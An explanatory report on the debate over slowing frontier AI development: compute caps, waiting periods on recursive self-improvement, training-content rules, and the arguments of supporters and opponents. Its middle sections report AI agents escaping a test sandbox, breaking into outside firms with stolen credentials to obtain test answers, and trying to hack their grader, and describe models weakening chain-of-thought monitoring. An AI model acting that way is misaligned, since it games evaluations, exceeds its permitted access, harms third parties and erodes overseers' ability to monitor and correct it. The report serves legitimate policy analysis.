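# Limiting AI capability or governing training content: the debate over slowing frontier development

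## What is being limited or governed, and how the debate arose

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer questions in medicine or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A handful of companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, the companies' staff, outside researchers and governments have disagreed about whether to cap the models' capability, or slow their improvement, until developers can show that they are safe. Another proposal would govern the material the models learn from without limiting their general capability. What each rule would affect depends on how a developer makes a model.

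### How a developer makes a frontier model

A developer first assembles training content, which is the text, code, images and other material the model will learn from. The developer gathers it from web pages, books, scientific papers and public code, licenses some, generates some with older models, and removes duplicates and junk. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

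Pretraining, the first and largest stage, turns that content into a model. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of chemistry, because all of these help it predict the next token. Developers choose the training content, but they don't choose each thing the model learns from it.

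A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which human raters, other models or automatic checks score its outputs and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. An automatic check can be as simple as running a program the model wrote to see whether it works. Post-training shapes how a model treats users and what it refuses to do, and it also adds skill. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although using more computing power in the initial training still helps.

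Every stage uses computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, and a common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. Pretraining a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. Post-training used to add only a small share to this, but that share has been growing lately. The finished model uses compute again whenever it runs, and it does better on hard problems in mathematics, software and science if it can use more compute for intermediate steps before answering.

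Companies now use AI models to help build the next ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, people in the field call it recursive self-improvement, and much of the recent alarm is about how fast this cycle could go.

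### Where a rule could apply

Suppose a company plans to build a model called Tern, of the size worked out above. An input rule would apply before or during training. It might forbid the company from training on laboratory protocols for making viruses spread more easily, or require it to disclose where its 20 trillion tokens came from. Content governance consists of rules about what training content may, must or must not include, and about what developers disclose. An input rule could also cap compute. Under a ceiling of 5 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to give Tern fewer parameters or train it on fewer tokens.

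A rule on abilities would apply to the resulting model, not to what the company gathered or spent to build it. If Tern scored above a set mark on a test of breaking into computer networks, for example, the company could not release it or train it further until outside auditors had accepted its safeguards. A rule on speed would let Tern reach any level of ability eventually, but would limit how soon it could get there.

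Compute is hard to place in this scheme because it is an input, but the people who want to cap it are worried about ability. Nobody can test Tern's abilities until some version of Tern exists, whereas the company can calculate its compute before training starts and an inspector can estimate it from the chips and the running time. A rule on compute therefore usually works as a stand-in for a rule on capability. In this report, a "capability limit" is a rule that a model may not exceed a stated level of ability, or a stand-in for it such as training compute, until the developer meets some condition. Content rules are narrower and target particular knowledge, such as how to enhance a pathogen, or particular dispositions, such as a readiness to deceive, so Tern could obey them all and still become the best programmer in the world.

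Speed and ability are hard to keep apart as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability, which is in effect a capability limit with a date attached. Their tentative proposals for the AI Futures Project, a research group, give an idea of how different the rules can look in practice:

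- Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside users and 25% on safety research that they publish almost in full. At most 5% would remain for everything else.
- Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- Companies would have to keep the existential risk they create, as independent assessors judge it, under a threshold such as 1% a month.

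An outright pause would halt the training or development of models beyond a stated level. To achieve this, the same group suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside users, which would leave none for training.

### The dangers in view

People on all sides of the debate have roughly the same dangers in mind, though they rank them differently. One is misuse, since a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Another is loss of human control, in which a capable system pursues something its developers never intended and people can no longer correct or stop it. A third is concentration of power, since whoever controls the most capable systems might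 escape every ordinary check. Autocracy and concentrated wealth are both on the list of risks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew up in January 2026, according to Quartz's summary. The last is disruption too fast for institutions to handle, which Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrates with Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

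No single kind of rule addresses all these dangers. Leaving virology out of Tern's training content might do a lot to prevent bioterrorism, but it would not protect an office worker whose job Tern can do.

### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of late 2026

The public argument began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols. The letter's web page now shows 31,810 signatures.

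The letter proposed a limit on capability, covering models "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a matter of inputs. Few people seem to have minded the difference at the time. The proposed six months ended in September without a pause. Amodei later wrote that the idea had "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

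The next large appeal was the Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform every human at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would have no fixed length, but would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reproduces the preamble, which lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

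The signatories were unusually varied, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and the institute's own tally has since passed 134,000.

Most of the pressure came from outside the companies until an accident in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan, two models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained the answers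 to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately choosing how fast frontier capability advances, which may involve slowing without stopping. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reports 1,224 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

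The seniority of the people who signed is more telling than that count. In an early tally that thezvi quotes, 546 signatures came from Anthropic, a little under half of the total, with 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Together, these signatories made up about 4% of the three workforces as LinkedIn recorded them.

Politicians and company heads soon went further than the earlier letter. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote in a letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Shortly afterwards, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the threat to humanity. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, and set out a plan ranging from outside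 evaluators inside each company to agreements between governments. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded the same day that slowing down would only let adversaries catch up. The ABC News report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to any coordinated effort.

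In a poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran the poll from 24 to 28 September and published it on 8 October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too quick, with an overall margin of error of 2.9 points. The interviews took place within weeks of the resignation and the chief executives' statements, which may have raised the 64% figure. Thinking that AI is developing too quickly also does not imply support for a particular limit, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to technological innovation.

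In November the leaders of two companies proposed more specific rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and repeated that he thought stopping or pausing was both infeasible and undesirable. Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common metric, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each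 increase in capability. Earlier appeals had asked for a halt or a ban, whereas these leaders assumed that capability would keep rising and proposed conditions for its growth.

### The three positions

By early December 2026 the field held three broad positions.

Supporters of capability limits want to bar developers from building models above a stated level, or to restrict how fast they may approach it, until they meet a safety condition. Their proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to ceilings that rise as safeguards improve.

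Opponents of capability limits hold that no rule should cap the general ability of AI models or deliberately slow its growth. They would instead address the dangers through safeguards, defences and rules on harmful uses.

Supporters of governing training content want rules for training data that specify what developers must exclude, include and disclose. These rules would target the particular knowledge and dispositions that make a model dangerous, while leaving general capability free to grow.

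## The case for limiting capability

Supporters of capability limits argue that an AI system far more capable than people could escape human control. They say developers are improving capability faster than alignment (making a system pursue what its developers and users intend) or monitoring. In their view, choosing training content carefully would not remove the danger, because the danger comes from the system's capability. They add that some mistakes would be irreversible, and conclude that developers should show that their safeguards work before building anything much more capable. The conclusion depends on each of these claims. For instance, there would be much less reason to wait if monitoring kept up with capability.

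### Systems far more capable than people may escape control

To keep control of a machine, people must be able to see what it is doing and to stop or correct it. A system that is better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could prevent them from doing either, even if it were not better at everything. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), points out that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough abilities. The more of these abilities it has, the harder it is for people to tell how capable it is.

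Supporters' main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed members for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but in September he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not present this as a calculated estimate.

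Altman and Brockman make the stronger claim, in a passage of their November statement quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose a perfectly aligned system redesigns a country's electricity grid in a way no engineer can follow. The system's goals match the engineers', and the design may be excellent. But the engineers can only accept or refuse it, because they can't check it for flaws or confirm that the system interpreted their request correctly. After ten years of accepting such designs, they could not run the grid without the system. If Altman and Brockman are right, success in alignment research would not be enough to make unlimited capability acceptable. However, their statement is short, and they assert the point more than they argue for it.

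Some critics doubt that systems of this kind are coming. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared them to a cat, according to To Vima. When Anthropic published its research on self-improving AI in June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the company had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control", as Futurism reported. He was responding to the evidence available before the July break-in, which is hard to describe as faster coding under human control. Even if LeCun is right, an AI could be dangerous without rivaling human intelligence in general, because it would only need to be better than the defenders at a few things, such as breaking into networks.

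### Alignment and monitoring lag behind

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment means that it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them, even when its instructions conflict or it faces a situation unlike its training. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, but it is difficult to make it generalise. Developers can train a model only in situations they have thought of or can simulate, and more capable models take on work that is increasingly unlike those situations.

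The usual method is to score a model's behaviour against a written specification during reinforcement learning. Pachocki says this can be very effective in the average case but brittle outside the situations that training covered. In the July incident, the agents respected a boundary against social engineering (tricking people into giving access) but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

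No one has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, so OpenAI depends on observing them. It hopes to catch problems mainly by monitoring the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers or acts. If training scores only the outcome and not the steps, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in them, and a person or another model can read the steps and catch it. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning itself. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI also wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on it.

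He now reports that OpenAI can rely on this check less and less, and gives three reasons:

- Models reason in the middle of exchanges with people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so training pressure leaks into text that the company meant to leave alone.
- Models are becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all. A monitor has nothing to read when a model solves a problem without putting the steps into words.

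The effect of pretraining matters most to the case for a limit, because a developer who makes a model more capable in the ordinary way also loses some of the ability to monitor it. Pachocki does not think the problem is hopeless. He suggests training monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity and studying how different training objectives interact, but he expects confidence in monitoring to become the bottleneck for AI progress in general. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, though a company has little to gain from announcing that its main safety check is becoming less reliable.

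A good objection to limiting capability, much of which comes from Pachocki, is that the useful advances in alignment have come out of work on capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was key to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. Had the industry stopped before then, it would not have this monitoring tool, which it now worries about losing. Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Supporters of a limit can accept this history. It shows that researchers need capable models to study, and they now have them. Amodei, who in 2023 thought a slowdown made little sense, calls the current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. The history does not show that developers should train the next model before anyone has properly studied the current ones.

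Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He adds that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own where it has to. His wording is loose, however, since he objects only to maximum speed and gives no date for "much longer". In the same essay, he says that OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher and directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier.

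### The danger lies in the ability, whatever the training content

Supporters of capability limits think developers can prevent a few hazards at most by leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data while letting other capabilities grow. Repairing a security flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it, and a model learns that skill from ordinary code. A developer who left out ordinary code would have no programming assistant to sell. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a novice needs particular protocols and a model that never saw them may be less helpful.

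Choosing content to give a model good dispositions has a different problem, which is that later training can undermine them. Suppose the makers of Tern, the imaginary model, fill its training content with examples of honest, careful assistants, and it leaves pretraining with similar habits. The company then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to achieve very hard objectives, which strengthens whatever achieves them. Pachocki writes that with enough of this training, a model can learn motivated reasoning, bending its aligned-seeming thoughts until they allow what the goal requires. A thought such as "I must stay inside the test environment" might become "getting out is probably part of the test". He believes this likely happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

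This one likely case, in a model he does not name, is weak evidence that hard training generally erodes good dispositions. The mechanism he describes is plausible, though, and the problem would presumably get worse as the objectives get harder.

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on what developers and societies do. Whether a model can help with a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can examine its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

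The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He and Amodei disagree about whether methods that work on a system its builders can mostly understand will keep working on one they can't. Evidence from today's models cannot settle this, and the builders would learn the answer by building the stronger system. This seems to be the main disagreement between people who want better safeguards and people who want a ceiling on capability. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he does not say in that passage what would persuade him.

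### Some mistakes may be permanent

People usually make a technology safe by trial and error, which works as long as they notice the errors and survive them. Supporters of limits think this approach may fail for advanced AI. A company can withdraw a product, but it cannot recall a system that has copied itself onto other people's machines, or switch off one that has become capable enough to stop its staff from doing so.

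In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere near. He argues that the driver has to stop, because slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is no remedy for someone who has no idea where the edge is.

But the image assumes that the danger is a sudden edge. On a slope, a driver would get warnings, and AI developers have had some so far. The July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, yet it helped to convince Amodei that the industry had to slow down. Supporters of limits reply that such warnings are harmless because the systems are weak, so small accidents will look reassuring until a system is strong enough to do lasting harm. That is a fair reply, but almost no run of experience could count against it.

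Delay also causes permanent losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that medicine could cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, a year's delay means the deaths of people who would have been treated in that year. Supporters of limits have to argue that losing control would do far more harm, including the loss of every later cure, and that waiting makes it appreciably less likely. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if researchers spend it on alignment. He doesn't estimate how large the reduction would be, and whether it outweighs the deaths caused by delay depends on its size.

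### Why progress should wait for proof

A capability limit would reverse the burden of proof. At present, a company may generally train a more capable model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Under a limit, the company would first have to show that its safeguards are adequate.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes three abilities: safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely; risk evaluation, the ability to track how much risk a given step involves; and capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint matters most when the other two abilities are poor, because a company that could measure the risk of its next model well and fix the problems it found would rarely have to wait.

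A company can limit capability alone, by agreement with others, or because a government requires it, and each approach has different drawbacks. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. For this reason, in a June publication, Anthropic endorsed a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Häggström rejects this condition, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever the others do.

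Pachocki identifies defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. On this argument, others will have dangerous AI, so people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections, perhaps against engineered pathogens. A ceiling that binds only careful developers could leave them without strong enough defences against attackers. Pachocki replies that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing forward at all costs seems absurd given the stakes. His more useful point is that there is a narrow window in which the best available models can significantly tighten the security of critical systems. Much of that work requires wider use of existing models, so a limit on training the next one would not hinder it unless attackers reached the next level of capability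 first.

### Four designs for a limit

People who accept this reasoning disagree about what the rule should restrict and what should lift it.

A ceiling on compute is the simplest limit to write down. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard national and international limits on the computation that anyone may use to train and run neural networks, verified by security features in the hardware. Aguirre wanted the limits to last indefinitely because his aim was to keep humanity from building superhuman general-purpose AI at all. An inspector can count operations without judging how intelligent a model is. But a fixed ceiling allows more capable models as methods improve. If better methods halve the compute that Tern needs, from 6 × 10^25 operations to 3 × 10^25, an equally capable model fits under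 a ceiling of 5 × 10^25. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling and would have to know by how much.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is scientific agreement and public support. No company can produce these by itself, which makes the ban hard to game. But the statement does not say who decides whether scientists agree, or how to tell whether the next model would be superintelligent. A developer could keep training stronger models and claim that each one falls short of superintelligence.

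Altman and Brockman propose limiting AI capability relative to human ability. The limit would rise from one threshold to the next as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people's own abilities grow. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, as Pachocki does. Constantin says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which fits Pachocki's account of how that check is weakening.

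Supporters of limiting capability do not want AI to stop improving. OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. It justifies both building and limiting AI on the grounds that people should gain power from it and remain in control. Constantin notes that OpenAI's statement names no first limit, no body to check compliance and no consequence for a laboratory that ignores the rule. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, commented the day after the statement that it amounted to having no limits at all.

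That criticism is too harsh on the idea, though it may be fair to the text. A limit that can be raised still constrains capability if somebody has the power to refuse the next increase, but the statement does not specify who. Tying the limit to human ability is also a problem if "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI assistance, because better AI would then raise the limit.

### Amodei's speed limit

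Amodei's proposals limit how fast capability grows, with ceilings on capability as a supplement. His September essay asked for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would have employee-like access to each company and check that it keeps its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Agreement with authoritarian governments would follow as far as possible.

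The essay of 30 November turned this into an outline for legislation. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying models without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei therefore wants a law that could halt a particular training run, although he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

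The newest proposal is a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor and that successor builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

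Suppose the company finishes training Tern on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, it could test Tern in March, and the waiting period alone would not prevent it from selling Tern. Its researchers could not use Tern to design or train the next model until 30 April, so until then they would work with Tern's predecessor. The wait gives people time to learn how Tern behaves before it is used to develop another model. It also prevents the fastest version of the loop, in which each new model is used to develop the next one from the day it is finished.

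Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, so in the example its researchers could use Tern from 15 March. During the wait, the company may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei presents the policy as a small first step and an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its safeguards. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, improve.

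*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, where a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström made a rougher estimate for a 14-day wait. He assumed six more generations of models before the point of no return and no progress during each wait, which gave 6 × 14 = 84 days. All three delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei himself hoped to gain.

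Total delay may be the wrong test for the 14-day rule, however. Amodei claims only that the rule stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately and gives researchers more time to study the new model. Reece, a software developer who mentions no stake in either company's proposal, thinks 14 days is short but would take the "recursive" out of recursive self-improvement. That may be true if two weeks is long enough to find a serious fault, but models may be getting better at hiding faults if Pachocki is right about their reasoning.

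### A limit on something nobody has defined

According to the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. A law curbing this practice would have to define it, and Anthropic alone has described it in two quite different ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that the company saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this recursive self-improvement. In June, Fortune reported Anthropic's stricter description, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people driving each step.

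The May description covers work that has been under way for years. Häggström quotes Amodei's examples of AI models that write code to filter data or make the mathematical operations on chips more efficient, and banning such work would stop ordinary engineering. Under the June description, recursive self-improvement has not begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. A ban that applies only once that happens might take effect after people had lost the ability to enforce it.

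Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum and says the field needs a principled way to draw a line on it. The waiting period is an ingenious answer because an inspector would only have to establish which model a company's researchers used and when, not whether the company had reached "full RSI". But someone would still have to decide what counts as "significantly greater capabilities" and when training ended, although developers keep adjusting a model long after pretraining. They would also have to separate work that improves capability from safety work, which Anthropic exempts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was both, since it made models better behaved and turned them into products that people wanted to use.

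Suppose a safety team asks Tern to find errors in the company's training software. Tern finds forty, and the next model trains faster as a result. Whether the team has broken the rule depends on a definition that the law does not yet provide. Lawmakers do set workable limits on matters of degree, and the drink-driving limit works because there is an agreed quantity to measure, blood alcohol. Evaluators embedded in the company could judge hard cases on the spot, but they would have to judge the purpose of the work, which has no agreed measure, while the company was in a hurry.

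### Advocates who sell frontier models

Altman, Brockman and Pachocki work for OpenAI, and Amodei and Clark for Anthropic. Both companies sell frontier models, and critics have pointed to this commercial interest, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also promote it. Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, Scientific American reported. In the same article, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

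In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and asks why the industry should then regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing development. A leading company has reasons to favor a rule that keeps every company in its current position, or one that only a rich company can afford to follow.

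Commercial motives do not explain why everyone on this side supports limits. Aguirre made his proposal from a nonprofit, and neither Häggström nor Mowshowitz is defending a frontier product. They generally want stricter limits than the companies do. Commercial motives tell us more about where the companies set the limit than about whether one is needed. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everybody but has imposed 14 on Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's report attributes the gap to investor pressure to keep pace. Investors do not seem to expect the package to cost Anthropic much. Parekh notes that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

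## The case against limiting capability

Most opponents of capability limits expect AI to be misused and to cause accidents, and some want stricter security and more outside testing. They object to capping AI's abilities or deliberately slowing its development because they think this would do more harm than good, and because somebody would have to hold the power to enforce it.

### Who opposes limits

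Opponents of limiting capability are a mixed group, and many have interests at stake. President Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). The article notes that wanting their country to lead can push governments towards faster development, and Trump's main worry is that China would take the lead.

Investors have put money into data centres that will pay off only if demand for AI keeps growing. When a crash in early November cut the stock market's value by about $3 trillion, some commentators blamed the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections and the regulation they expected to follow. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, say this rewrites history. AI stocks had fallen sharply before the vote, and in mid-October the research firm Gartner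 had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right, investors had good reason to worry about AI before anyone limited it.

A ceiling on training would limit the use of computing power that chip makers such as Nvidia sell, though how much they would lose depends on its design. The AI Futures Project's proposal that companies spend 70% of their compute on serving outside users, for example, would still require many chips. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fear rules that only large companies with closed models can satisfy.

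Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who don't sell models, make the most developed version of the case. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate there and a senior fellow at Mozilla, which makes open-source software. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) announced that they are turning their argument into a book for publication in 2027. The book gives them some stake in being right, though it is small compared with Nvidia's.

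### Benefits that a limit could delay

A limit would delay or prevent whatever good the missing models would have done. Some of the best measurements come from medicine.

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system questions a simulated patient, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. A single language model plays five doctors, as the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang (2026) explains. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks up to three tests a round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the costs and check the work. On 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right about 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical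 Superintelligence* (2026) reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians.

The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage because Microsoft left out specialists, as the technology site ITHome (2026) noted, and they usually handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients, and that a hospital study is still to come. In an earlier version, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that Microsoft had denied those physicians textbooks and colleagues. The physicians in the new study had reference materials and did better, but they still scored far below the system.

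It is less clear whether these gains require more capable models. In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ran a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an old gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy. This case supports using existing models better. But according to Microsoft's own data, much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and the physician Yusuf Yeşil concludes in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) that the models "still do the heavy lifting". The system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Neither model would exist if governments had turned the 2023 letter's proposed pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 into a lasting moratorium.

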